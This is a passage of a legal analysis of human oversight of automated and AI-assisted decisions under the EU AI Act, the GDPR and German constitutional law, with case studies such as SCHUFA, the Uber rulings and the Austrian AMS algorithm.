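An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, as ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* points out. This limits the exemption considerably in the benefits office. A system profiles claimants if it uses their personal circumstances to predict how likely they are to give false information, so its provider cannot claim the exemption by calling it preparatory. A benefits system falls under Annex III if it evaluates people's eligibility, and one could still dispute whether selecting them for a check does that.

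If a system is exempt, the provider does not have to design it for oversight under Article 14, and the authority has no duties under Articles 26 and 27. Article 86 does not apply either, because it also depends on high-risk classification. Article 22 GDPR often will not apply, since an official normally makes the decision after the system has performed a preparatory task. The person affected still has a hearing, reasons and the objection procedure, but may never find out that AI was involved.

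The provider makes the first assessment and has a commercial interest in the result. It must document its reasons, show them to the authorities on request and register the system in a public EU database. The Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act would have abolished this registration. The legislators kept it but no longer require providers to enter a summary of their reasons. The database therefore still shows which condition a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks the condition is met.

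### One decision, two sets of rules

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves data protection law largely unaffected, so an authority may have to comply with both the Act and the GDPR. Providing human oversight does not allow the authority to make an automated decision that Article 22 GDPR prohibits. If a law authorises the decision, any duty to provide oversight under the Act still applies.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about individuals that are based on personal data, whatever technology produces them. The AI Act's oversight duties apply to AI systems with a high-risk purpose, whether or not they use personal data or decide anything alone. Under the GDPR, individuals have a right against the controller, which they normally use after the decision. The AI Act places duties on providers and deployers that begin when the system is designed and continue as long as the deployer uses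 it, even if nobody complains.

The GDPR and the AI Act would both apply to a learning system that grants or refuses housing benefit without an official's involvement. Under the GDPR, the authority needs an authorising law, and a refused claimant must be able to have a human re-examine the case. Under the AI Act, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the authority must assign competent overseers, assess the risks in advance and inform claimants. If the overseers notice that the system is refusing an unusual number of self-employed people, they can stop it.

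The broadcasting fee falls under the GDPR but not the AI Act, assuming that the broadcaster's program applies fixed rules. The fee notice is an automated decision with legal effects, so Article 22 of the GDPR applies. The program is not an AI system. Even if the broadcaster replaced it with a learning system, the AI Act's oversight duties would not apply, because Annex III does not list broadcasting fees. If the program sends wrong notices to an entire street, the GDPR's general duties and German administrative law still require the broadcaster to act, but Article 26 of the AI Act does not require it to appoint overseers.

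A safety system for a city's traffic lights can fall under the AI Act alone. Such a system might use sensors in the road to detect a car that will not stop at a red light, and keep the other lights red until the car has passed. If the sensors record speed and position but nothing that identifies the driver, the GDPR does not apply. The system can be high-risk because Annex III includes safety components in road traffic. If it is, its operator must be able to stop it safely. Articles 27 and 86 exclude this category, so the city does not need a fundamental rights impact assessment and a driver has no right to an explanation.

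Authorities more often use AI to support a human decision, as the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees does with its language analysis. The general rules of the GDPR apply because the recording of the applicant's speech is personal data, but Article 22 does not apply if an official genuinely makes the decision. The system is probably high-risk, because Annex III covers assistance in examining asylum applications, including the assessment of evidence. The AI Act then closes part of the gap that the word "solely" leaves in the GDPR, because the official must be competent to question the analysis and the applicant can ask what role it played.

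### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed to postpone them on 19 November 2025, the same day it proposed to rewrite Article 22 GDPR. The postponement proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved much faster than the GDPR proposal. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, which Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) summarises. Parliament approved it on 16 June, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records, and the Council followed on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

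The rules on high-risk systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those on AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The delay covers the classification rules in Article 6, the design duty in Article 14, the deployer's duties in Article 26 and the impact assessment in Article 27.

The Act generally applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, a deadline the Omnibus left unchanged. A benefits office that introduces a system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the oversight duties apply, unless its design changes significantly.

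The legislators justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards and national enforcement authorities. Providers that follow an official EU standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), in its version of 21 October 2026, reports that the standardisation bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one such standard, on quality management. A developer of a benefits system therefore still has no official standard for what makes oversight "effective".

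This is a good reason to postpone Article 14 but a weaker one to postpone Article 26(2), because an authority does not need a technical standard to train its overseers, give them enough time and let them depart from the system's output. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite criticism of the Omnibus, arguing that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly postponed those demands.

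This description is largely accurate for human oversight. The Omnibus did not change Articles 14, 26 or 86, and according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026), it left the substance of Annex III unchanged. In the impact assessment, authorities may now refer to or reuse parts of their data protection assessment, which saves work if the same risks appear in both. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Article 26, which could clarify what training and authority overseers need.

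The Omnibus did weaken one related duty. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", the knowledge needed to use AI systems sensibly. Providers and deployers now only have to take measures to support its development, and the article expressly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. Regardless of this change, overseers of high-risk systems must have the necessary competence once Article 26(2) applies.

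### What applies in December 2026

An authority that uses AI in December 2026 must already comply with the weaker literacy duty and avoid the practices that Article 5 has banned since February 2025. One of these is using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts connected to a crime, so whether a system is lawful can depend on what the human contributes. Since August 2026 providers have also had to design chatbots so that people know they are communicating with AI, unless this is obvious.

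It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. It belongs to a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone, so on paper the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the classification rules do not apply until December 2027. The transitional rule also exempts operators, a term that includes deployers, from "this Regulation" as a whole if their systems were already in service before that date, unless the design changes significantly from then on.

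A claimant could reply that the legislators postponed three sections of the Act and would have included Article 86 if they had wanted to postpone it too. Annex III already exists, and it is usually clear from the list whether a benefits system is covered. Still, an authority has a strong argument that it does not yet owe an explanation under Article 86, because every system it now uses entered service before December 2027. Until a court decides otherwise, a claimant in Germany has a stronger case under the GDPR's right to information, if the decision was automated, and under the authority's duty to give reasons.

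## When is a human really involved? Rulings from 2017 to 2026

Article 22 GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation may be able to avoid it by involving an employee in the decision. Since 2017, courts and regulators have had to decide how much that employee must contribute, in cases concerning air passengers, drivers, borrowers and job seekers. In the two rulings on air passengers, the Court of Justice applied rules other than Article 22 but explained in detail what a human check has to achieve.

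### Air passengers: Opinion 1/15 and *Ligue des droits humains*

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record with details such as the route, payment method and luggage. Police and border authorities use computers to compare these records with databases of wanted people and with risk criteria, for example a combination of route and booking pattern that smugglers often use. A match can lead to questioning, a search or an arrest.

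In 2014 the EU and Canada signed an agreement on sending such records to the Canadian authorities. The European Parliament asked the Court of Justice whether it was compatible with the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects privacy and personal data. The agreement already prohibited Canada from basing decisions that significantly harmed a passenger solely on automated processing.

In Opinion 1/15 of 26 July 2017, the Court explained that this prohibition required a person to re-examine each of the computers' matches individually, by non-automated means, before the authorities took any measure against the passenger. The computers worked with unverified data and general assumptions about who might be dangerous, so some matches were bound to be wrong. The Court held that the EU could not conclude the agreement as it stood, but for other reasons, including the transfer of sensitive data.

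The EU adopted its own directive on passenger records on the same day as the GDPR. In each member state, a passenger information unit screens the records, and its staff must review every match by non-automated means before passing it to the police. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the national law that implemented the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether the directive complied with the Charter.

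On 21 June 2022, in case C-817/19, the Court upheld the directive, but only on a narrow reading. One of its concerns was the number of errors. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that the match was wrong for at least five out of every six people the computers identified. If the reviewers had approved all the computers' results, most of the people reported to the police would have been reported by mistake.

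The Court set several conditions for the review:

- The unit must give its reviewers clear and objective criteria, so that they can tell whether a match concerns someone who may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the screening has discriminated against anyone.
- The reviewers must follow a uniform practice, so that the outcome does not depend on who happens to handle the match.
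- The unit may not pass on a match if the review reveals no reasonable suspicion.
- It must document the processing so that the unit itself and the supervisory authority can check whether it was lawful.
- The police must take the reviewer's conclusion into account and, where appropriate, prefer it to the computer's result.
- Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court, although the authorities need not disclose the criteria themselves during the administrative procedure.

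The Court also ruled out self-learning systems. The directive allows screening only against criteria fixed in advance, and these systems can change their criteria or the weight of each without human intervention or review. Apart from the directive's wording, the Court argued that if nobody can tell why the program singled out a passenger, the reviewer cannot properly check the match and the passenger cannot effectively challenge it in court.

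Freezing a trained model removes the objection to changing criteria, but the objection to opacity still applies if nobody can explain how the model reached its result. The judgment therefore does not fully settle whether passenger information units may use frozen models. A unit that used one would at least have to show that its reviewers could understand the matches.

These rules are stricter than Article 22(3) GDPR because the passenger does not have to ask for a human review, and the review takes place before any harm occurs. The rules do not bind a benefits office that uses software to flag suspicious claims, but the office faces the same problem if many of its flags are wrong and its staff do not know what to check.

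### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

Uber runs its European business from the Netherlands, so drivers from other countries have sued it there. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled differently in two cases about drivers whom Uber had excluded from its app for alleged fraud. In March it accepted Uber's explanation that employees had examined the suspicions, and found that the decisions were not solely automated. On 14 April it ordered Uber to reinstate UK drivers whom an algorithm had dismissed. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), the court concluded that these decisions could count as solely automated. Uber did not appear in the second case, so the court heard no account of a human review.

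The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the human contribution more closely in its judgments of 4 April 2023. In one case, drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud asked what data and reasoning the decisions were based on. They relied on the GDPR's right to information about the logic of automated decisions, so the court had to decide whether Article 22 applied. Uber replied that employees in a specialised risk team had investigated the drivers and made the decisions.

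The court was not convinced that these employees' involvement was more than a symbolic act. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before Uber excluded them, and the messages they received were too general to show that anyone had considered their individual conduct. Uber had also failed to explain what qualifications and knowledge its employees had. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated and ordered Uber to provide the information.

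The lack of a conversation with the driver does not prove that the review was superficial, because a reviewer can study routes carefully without calling the driver. But it does mean that the reviewer saw only what the system had recorded and could not learn, for example, that a detour was due to a closed road. The lack of information about the employees matters more, because nobody outside Uber could know how they worked. The court found only that Uber had not shown that its employees had done enough.

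An authority could lose a case in the same way. If the file contains a computer's recommendation followed by an official's electronic approval, the authority may be unable to prove a year later that the official considered the case.

In parallel judgments on Uber and its competitor Ola, the Court of Appeal considered the platforms' everyday operations. Uber's software allocated rides and set fares, and Ola's calculated a fraud probability score and an earnings profile for each driver. The court treated these as automated decisions too. Losing one ride costs a driver little, but the software allocates every ride and so influences the driver's whole income.

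The parties later disputed whether Uber had provided the required information. The main issue had shifted from the employees' reviews to the automated flags on drivers' accounts that had triggered those reviews. The program chooses which drivers to investigate, even if an employee then investigates each one carefully. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice dealt with a similar sequence, in which a human decision follows a computer's assessment.

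### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned a dispute much like the one the German Federal Court of Justice had decided in the credit agency's favour in 2014. A woman, OQ, did not get a loan after SCHUFA had sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weight secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

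The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She sued the commissioner in the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a contract.

The Court interpreted "decision" in Article 22(1) broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The calculation was automated, as the Wiesbaden court had already assumed in its question. The Court also concluded that the score affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. Calculating the score is therefore an automated decision, at least where the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit.

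Under this reasoning, a bank employee who signs the refusal does not prevent the score from being a solely automated decision, because the Court looked for automation in the calculation of the score, where no human was involved. The bank's behaviour mattered only to how seriously the score affected the applicant. The more closely lenders follow a score, the more effect it has, and the clearer it becomes that the score is itself a decision.

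The Court chose this interpretation mainly because Article 22 would otherwise be easy to circumvent. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the score would be mere preparation, and the agency would not have to meet the article's conditions. OQ, like borrowers after the German judgment of 2014, would then have been unable to get an explanation of the score from either the agency or the bank.

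In this judgment, the Court said little about how much a human must contribute. It did not examine what happened inside the bank or what kind of review would have been enough. It described the score's influence in several ways but did not set a threshold. A national court must therefore establish how strongly the recipient relies on a score in practice.

The case then went back to the Wiesbaden court, as the law firm Michalsons also reports. The court had to decide whether German law authorised the scoring. It had already expressed serious doubts, because the relevant provision, § 31 BDSG, regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

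Other authorities and courts have since applied Article 22 to credit checks. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions that in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority declared automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers. The Court of Justice returned to credit scoring in February 2025, but in that case it dealt with the information that the customer could demand. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the case, which was about a phone contract for €10 a month.

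### Officials who mostly follow a recommendation

The SCHUFA judgment concerned a credit agency and its customers, but authorities also combine an automated assessment with a human decision. Suppose a benefits office uses a system that recommends granting or refusing each housing benefit application. A caseworker sees the recommendation and the file, and signs the decision. Over a year, the system recommends refusal 1,000 times, and the caseworkers refuse 970 of these applications.

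If the judgment applies here, the recommendation may itself be the automated decision, despite the caseworker's signature. SCHUFA's score counted as an automated decision even though a bank employee decided afterwards.

The office could object that the Court was dealing with three parties, where the agency knew the formula and the bank made the decision. An authority that runs its own system knows how it works and also decides the case, so it can explain both. On this view, the only question is whether the caseworker really made the decision.

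The objection has some force, because the Court expressly referred to the three parties when it warned of circumvention. Still, the better view is that the judgment can apply within one authority. Otherwise, a signature would be enough to remove the claimant's special right to information and right to human intervention, even if the system had in effect determined the result. It would also be strange if claimants had better protection when the office bought its scores from an outside agency than when it calculated them itself.

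The 970 refusals alone do not show that the caseworkers relied too much on the system. If 30 recommendations were wrong and the caseworkers corrected exactly these, they made no mistakes. If 150 were wrong and they corrected only 30, they wrongly refused 120 people. The agreement rate is 97% in both cases. To tell them apart, the office would need experienced staff to decide a sample of the files without seeing the recommendations.

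A court might not make this distinction. In SCHUFA it was enough that a low score almost always led to a refusal, and the Court did not ask whether the banks had good reasons for trusting the scores. Read literally, the ruling would mean that an accurate system always makes the decision, because careful officials will usually agree with it. But an official who examines the file and independently reaches the same conclusion does not "draw" on the recommendation in the ordinary sense. A high agreement rate should therefore be a reason to investigate further, and the authority should have to explain it.

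If the recommendation is an automated decision, the office needs an authorising law under Article 22(2)(b). German procedural law does not require one in this situation, because § 35a VwVfG and § 31a SGB X concern administrative acts issued without an official, and here an official issues the act. An office could therefore comply with its procedural code and still breach the GDPR.

§ 31a SGB X lets a program decide alone, but requires an official as soon as there is a reason to treat a case individually, for instance because the law leaves discretion. The office might argue that the provision must also allow a program to make recommendations, since that is the milder measure. This is plausible for simple cases, but offices are most likely to use recommendations in the cases that require an official. The official is meant to exercise judgement there, so the provision can hardly authorise a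 system whose recommendations officials almost always adopt.

### The Austrian employment service's algorithm

Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, had to apply it to a public body in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). The ruling describes a statistical model that the public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), had been developing since 2016 to estimate job seekers' chances on the labour market. Counsellors were to use it for all job seekers from 1 January 2021.

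The model calculated how likely a person was to be employed for a certain number of days within a set period. It used data such as age group, gender, citizenship group, education, health impairments, care duties, previous career and the state of the regional labour market. It placed each person in a group with high, medium or low chances. It did not include motivation, debts, addiction or housing problems. The counsellor was supposed to discuss the result with the job seeker and then choose a support strategy. If the job seeker disagreed with the assessment of their chances, the counsellor had to record this.

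In August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system from its planned starting date, unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. It argued that no law expressly allowed this kind of profiling and that the system made automated decisions. The authority acknowledged that internal guidelines gave counsellors the final say. But job seekers could not enforce these guidelines against the AMS, and some counsellors might rely on the result alone.

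The AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. The court found that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention, whereas the model merely gave counsellors information. The guidelines required counsellors to discuss the result and decide for themselves, and the AMS had trained them to question it.

The data protection authority had pointed out that counselling sessions had become shorter, so counsellors might routinely adopt the calculated value. The Federal Administrative Court considered this risk irrelevant to whether the system was lawful. It treated routine adoption as a question of whether the AMS adequately prevented unauthorised use of its data.

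This part of the reasoning is weak. A counsellor who adopts the value because she has ten minutes for each person is responding to conditions that the AMS has created, not misusing the system. Experiments on deference to computers suggest that this is a real risk. Guidelines and training are evidence of what an organisation wants its staff to do, but the effect on job seekers depends on what the staff actually do.

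The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA judgment and annulled the lower court's decision on 21 December 2023. But it agreed with the AMS that the law describing the employment service's tasks and listing the data it may use was precise enough as a general basis for the processing, including the use of health data. The law did not have to name the model or the type of processing. In the court's view, the special risks of profiling fall under Article 22.

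The deciding question was therefore whether the system made automated decisions. After SCHUFA, the lower court could no longer answer this merely by stating that the counsellor had the final say. The answer depended on how strongly the calculated value determined the counsellor's decision. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Administrative Decisions*, also trace the development from SCHUFA to this case. This development suggests that the SCHUFA reasoning can apply to a body that both calculates a score and acts on it.

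The annulment left open whether the AMS system was lawful, and the Federal Administrative Court had to decide the case again. This was difficult because the data protection authority had banned the system before it was due to start. In SCHUFA, the Wiesbaden court could refer to what banks usually did, but for a new system a court has to predict how counsellors will behave, using evidence such as test runs, the time available for each conversation and what happens to counsellors who disagree with the result.

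A second difficulty is whether placing job seekers in a group has a "similarly significant" effect on them, a question the data protection authority raised in its appeal. The placement itself does not refuse them benefits. The effect is probably significant enough if the group determines whether someone gets an expensive training course. This is less clear if the group only influences how often the counsellor invites them to a meeting.

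### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the AP's summary in the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. They also deactivated the accounts of drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

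The case started in France, where the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The AP led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the AP classified the deactivations as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

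The AP objected that no human had reviewed the decisions before the drivers lost their income. It therefore did not have to assess the quality of a human review, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had done in 2023. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in a statement quoted by PPC Land that a human being should have looked at these decisions first.

Uber disputes important parts of this account. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, describes temporary suspensions based on automated findings that drivers had, for example, taken unnecessary detours to increase the fare or accepted trips they did not intend to complete. Uber replied that such suspensions were usually brief, that drivers could dispute them, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. TechSpot adds that Uber describes the policies as historical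 and says its current process includes human reviews and stronger safeguards.

Whether people or computers made the permanent deactivations is a question of fact, and the courts will have to examine the evidence. Uber's public reply about the temporary suspensions mainly concerns their length and the possibility of a later challenge, neither of which shows that a human took part in the original decision. A short suspension may be too minor to count as a significant effect, but a driver who lives on daily earnings can lose a lot in a few days.

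A decision also still falls under Article 22 if the person affected can challenge it later. Under paragraph 3, later review is a safeguard for automated decisions that fall under one of the exceptions. It can help make such a decision lawful, but the decision remains automated. Otherwise, any organisation could avoid the prohibition by setting up a complaints department.

Uber also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. This figure covers only low ratings in a single year, so it does not show how many drivers the temporary fraud suspensions affected. The AP based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The maximum fine is 4% of turnover, and PPC Land calculates that this one is about 1.85%.

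Uber has appealed, and no court had issued a final decision by 8 October 2026, according to the EDPB. The AP says the company has stopped the violations.

PPC Land notes that the analysis would have been different under the Commission's 2025 proposal to amend Article 22. This is true of the contract exception, because Uber could then have argued that automated suspensions were necessary for its contracts with drivers even though an employee could have decided on them. Uber would still have needed to offer human intervention and inform the drivers properly.

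### The test for "solely", and its limits

Together, the rulings suggest that a decision is not solely automated if a person assesses the individual case before the decision takes effect and can reach a different result. The timing of the assessment was decisive for the AP and for the Court of Justice in the air passenger cases. If an organisation says someone reviewed the case in time, as Uber said of its risk team in Amsterdam, it also matters how meaningful that person's contribution was.

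The reviewer needs more than a formal power to disagree. They need information beyond the computer's result, because otherwise they have nothing to compare it with. This is why the Court of Justice worried about opaque systems, and why the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered it relevant that nobody had spoken to the drivers. The reviewer must also know enough to judge the case and be realistically able to depart from the recommendation.

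The organisation should be able to prove all this. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber largely for lack of evidence, and the CJEU reiterated in the SCHUFA judgment that controllers must be able to demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR's principles. An authority should therefore record how often officials depart from recommendations and, at least in cases with serious consequences, why an official agreed with one.

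Even if a human makes the final decision, courts may have to consider whether an earlier automated step already determined it. They have not said how strong the influence must be. A system that officials follow in 97% of cases would probably meet the threshold, but it is unclear whether one they follow in 80% of cases would. The Court of Justice has not decided whether its SCHUFA reasoning applies when the same authority both calculates the score and makes the decision.

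It is also unclear which human must intervene if the score itself is the decision. Article 22(3) refers to the controller, which in OQ's case was SCHUFA. A SCHUFA employee could correct her score, but the bank would decide on the loan and might not know that the score was wrong. This is easier within an authority, because the same official can have the data corrected and then decide the application again.

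If a program marks a housing benefit claim as suspicious, an official may investigate it thoroughly and personally decide on the benefit without anyone having questioned why the program selected the claim. The selection probably does not affect the claimant significantly if it only leads to an extra letter asking for a bank statement. If the office stops the payments during the investigation, however, the selection resembles Uber's temporary suspensions.

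Regulators will be able to examine such questions in recruitment, which the European Data Protection Board has chosen as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action in 2027. Suppose that 400 people apply for a job at a city administration, a program ranks them, and a personnel officer carefully reads the top 20 applications. The officer really decides who gets the job. But probably nobody assessed the other 380 applicants after the program ranked them, even though a human signed their rejections.

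## Laws that let AI decide: constitutional limits and new statutes, 2018 to 2026

Article 22 GDPR lets a national legislature authorise automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards. In Germany, such a law must also comply with the Basic Law, which has no rule on machines. Bremen's 1947 state constitution has one, quoted by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer: "Man outranks technology and machines". Elsewhere, lawyers who want to keep officials involved must rely on more general principles.

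### Constitutional reasons for keeping an official

Defenders of automation usually reply that programs treat people equally and decide quickly, and that courts can correct the programs' mistakes. This answers some constitutional arguments better than others.

Article 1 of the Basic Law protects human dignity, which the state violates if it treats a person as a mere object. In 1969 the Federal Constitutional Court applied this idea to official statistics and held that the state may not compulsorily register and catalogue someone's entire personality. The state arguably does something similar when a program reduces an applicant to data and decides the case without anyone reading the file.

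For simple decisions, equal treatment is a good answer to the objection from dignity. A clerk who looks up a parking fee in a table shows the driver no more respect than a program does, and a fixed-rule program will not charge her more because of her accent. The answer is weaker when the authority has to judge the person. Suppose two asylum seekers describe the same arrest, and one of them hesitates over the dates because the police tortured her. Somebody has to recognise that her hesitation means something different. Dignity is therefore a reason for human involvement in decisions about credibility or character, but it does not support a general ban on automated decisions.

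The rule of law requires the administration to act according to statute. A fixed-rule program arguably does this more reliably than officials, but a learning system only estimates the correct result from earlier decisions. Even if 98% of its results are correct, the law does not permit the 2% that are wrong.

Courts can correct these errors only for people who go to court. If the system issues 100,000 notices, 2,000 of them are wrong, and one in ten people who receive a wrong notice contests it successfully, 1,800 wrong notices remain in force. Officials also make mistakes, perhaps more of them, so an authority should compare the system with the officials it actually has. But officials' mistakes tend to vary between offices, whereas a system can make the same mistake about every self-employed applicant in the country.

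The right to be heard has an express constitutional basis only for court proceedings. For proceedings before authorities, German lawyers derive it from the rule of law and human dignity. The argument for requiring an official is that a hearing makes sense only if someone listens and can change their mind. This has become less convincing as a technical claim, since current language models can read a free-text statement and take it into account. German law also lets an authority make up for a missed hearing later, but a hearing in court, perhaps a year after the refusal, is little help to someone who needed the benefit to pay rent. The speed of automated decisions is therefore an advantage here only if the person can also reach an official quickly.

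The last argument, from democracy, rests on Article 20(2) of the Basic Law, under which all state authority comes from the people. The Constitutional Court therefore requires a chain of legitimation from the voters through parliament and government to the official who decides, but a program holds no office and a minister cannot discipline it. Under Article 33(4), the state should also, as a rule, entrust the regular exercise of its sovereign powers to civil servants.

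Equal treatment and speed do not answer the democratic argument, and court review answers it only in part, because judges examine whether a decision was lawful and are not accountable to voters for it. Bull gave a better reply in 1964, arguing that officials exercise their will when they hand a procedure over to a machine. With fixed rules, the minister can explain the rule to parliament and order a programmer to change it. With a learning system, the minister can take responsibility for choosing the system but may be unable to say which criterion led to a refusal. The democratic argument therefore requires officials to control the criteria, but not necessarily to handle each notice. The French Constitutional Council reached a similar position in 2018.

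### Decision 2018-765 DC

France amended its data protection act of 1978 to align it with the GDPR. The amendment allowed authorities to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm, which the original act had forbidden for decisions that judged people's behaviour. A group of senators challenged this change before the Constitutional Council, which can review French statutes before they take effect. They argued that an authority using self-learning algorithms would give up its power to set the rules, and that nobody could know these rules in advance.

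The Council upheld the amendment on 12 June 2018. In its view, the act only allowed authorities to apply rules and criteria that the controller had defined beforehand. The Council also relied on several safeguards:

- The decision must state that the authority used an algorithm, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not base the decision solely on the algorithm.
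- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not decide the appeal solely by algorithm.
- A court can require the authority to disclose the algorithm's features.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.
- The controller must understand the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how it worked in their case.

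The Council concluded from the last condition that an algorithm may not be the sole basis of a decision if it can revise its own rules without the controller's control and validation.

This rules out a benefits system that keeps adjusting itself to new cases. It does not expressly rule out a model that stops learning before it is used, since the authority can validate that version first, but such a model could still fail the other conditions. If an authority knows only that the model was right in 98% of test cases, it has not defined the criteria and cannot explain a refusal in detail.

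French law thus guarantees a second decision that does not rest on the algorithm alone, which German law leaves largely to the objection procedure. French law does not require an official to be involved in the first decision.

### The police data judgment of 2023

The German Federal Constitutional Court addressed learning systems on 16 February 2023, in a case about police data analysis. Hesse and Hamburg had allowed their police to link separate databases and search them automatically for connections between people, places and objects. Hesse used software from the American company Palantir, while Hamburg had not yet used this power.

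Both provisions allowed the police to run these analyses to prevent future crimes even if there was no sufficiently specific danger. The Court held that they therefore violated the right to informational self-determination, which protects people's control over their personal data. It declared Hamburg's provision void and left Hesse's in force, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023.

The Court saw a particular risk in learning systems. In an ordinary search, police officers look for patterns they have chosen. A learning system can generate new patterns and link them in further steps, so it may produce far-reaching assumptions about a person that are hard to check. The Court cited the EU judgment on passenger screening and warned that such a system could move further away from what people had programmed until the state lost control of it. It allowed learning systems but required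 special procedural safeguards because their results are hard to trace. A legislature can also make the interference less serious by excluding learning systems.

In this case, police officers, not a machine, would have decided whether to question someone or search a flat. The judgment matters for administration because it shows that a legislature may violate the constitution by allowing too much analysis beforehand, even if it leaves every final decision to an official.

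### Why discretion is the hard case

The argument that courts can correct mistakes later is weakest for discretionary decisions, because a court only checks whether the authority stayed within the limits of its discretion. If no official has weighed the circumstances, the judge will not do so either.

Suppose a café owner wants to put tables on the pavement. The city has discretion over such permits, and its guideline requires at least 1.5 metres of pavement to remain free. The tables would leave only 1.4 metres, but the city closed the street to cars last year and pedestrians now walk on the road. A program that applies the guideline would refuse the permit. An official might grant it, because the reason for the guideline no longer applies to this street.

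On the stricter view, which the Bundestag's Finance Committee took in 2016, AI can never exercise discretion. Parliament grants discretion because it cannot foresee every case, and it wants a responsible person to decide what is fair in the case at hand. German lawyers call this aim *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*. A system trained on a city's old permits could predict what the city would have decided in the past, but those permits would not reflect a newly closed street. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer contrast tax law, which consists largely of routine measures, with police law, where measures can severely restrict someone's freedom and so need individual analysis.

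Those who would allow AI within set guidelines reply that officials rarely decide without guidance. Authorities adopt guidelines so that two caseworkers do not treat the same café differently, and the constitutional principle of equality normally obliges them to follow their own practice. If 280 of 300 applications clearly fall under a guideline, the city exercised its discretion for those 280 when it adopted the guideline. A program can then apply the guideline to them and pass the other 20 to an official. Ludwigs and Velling accept this where a binding guideline leaves no choice.

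The second view describes everyday administration better, but it depends on someone recognising the unusual cases. This was a strong objection in 2016, when a program could hardly have understood a letter about a closed street. A current language model can read the letter and explain why the guideline does not fit. It could also write a persuasive reason for granting the permit, but once the city has departed from its guideline for one café, the next owner can demand the same. The exception is therefore a small policy decision about who may use the pavement, and under the democratic argument, someone who answers to the city's elected leadership should make it.

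A reasonable compromise is to let the program grant applications that clearly meet the guideline and leave refusals and exceptions to officials. This does not protect everyone either. A neighbour who uses a wheelchair may object to a permit that the program granted correctly under the guideline. An official should then consider her objection as carefully as the café owner's application.

### Statutes that open the way further

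The 2017 provisions allow authorities to issue administrative acts without an official's involvement only if a law permits this for the procedure in question, at least outside tax and social law. Several newer texts are broader or deal specifically with AI.

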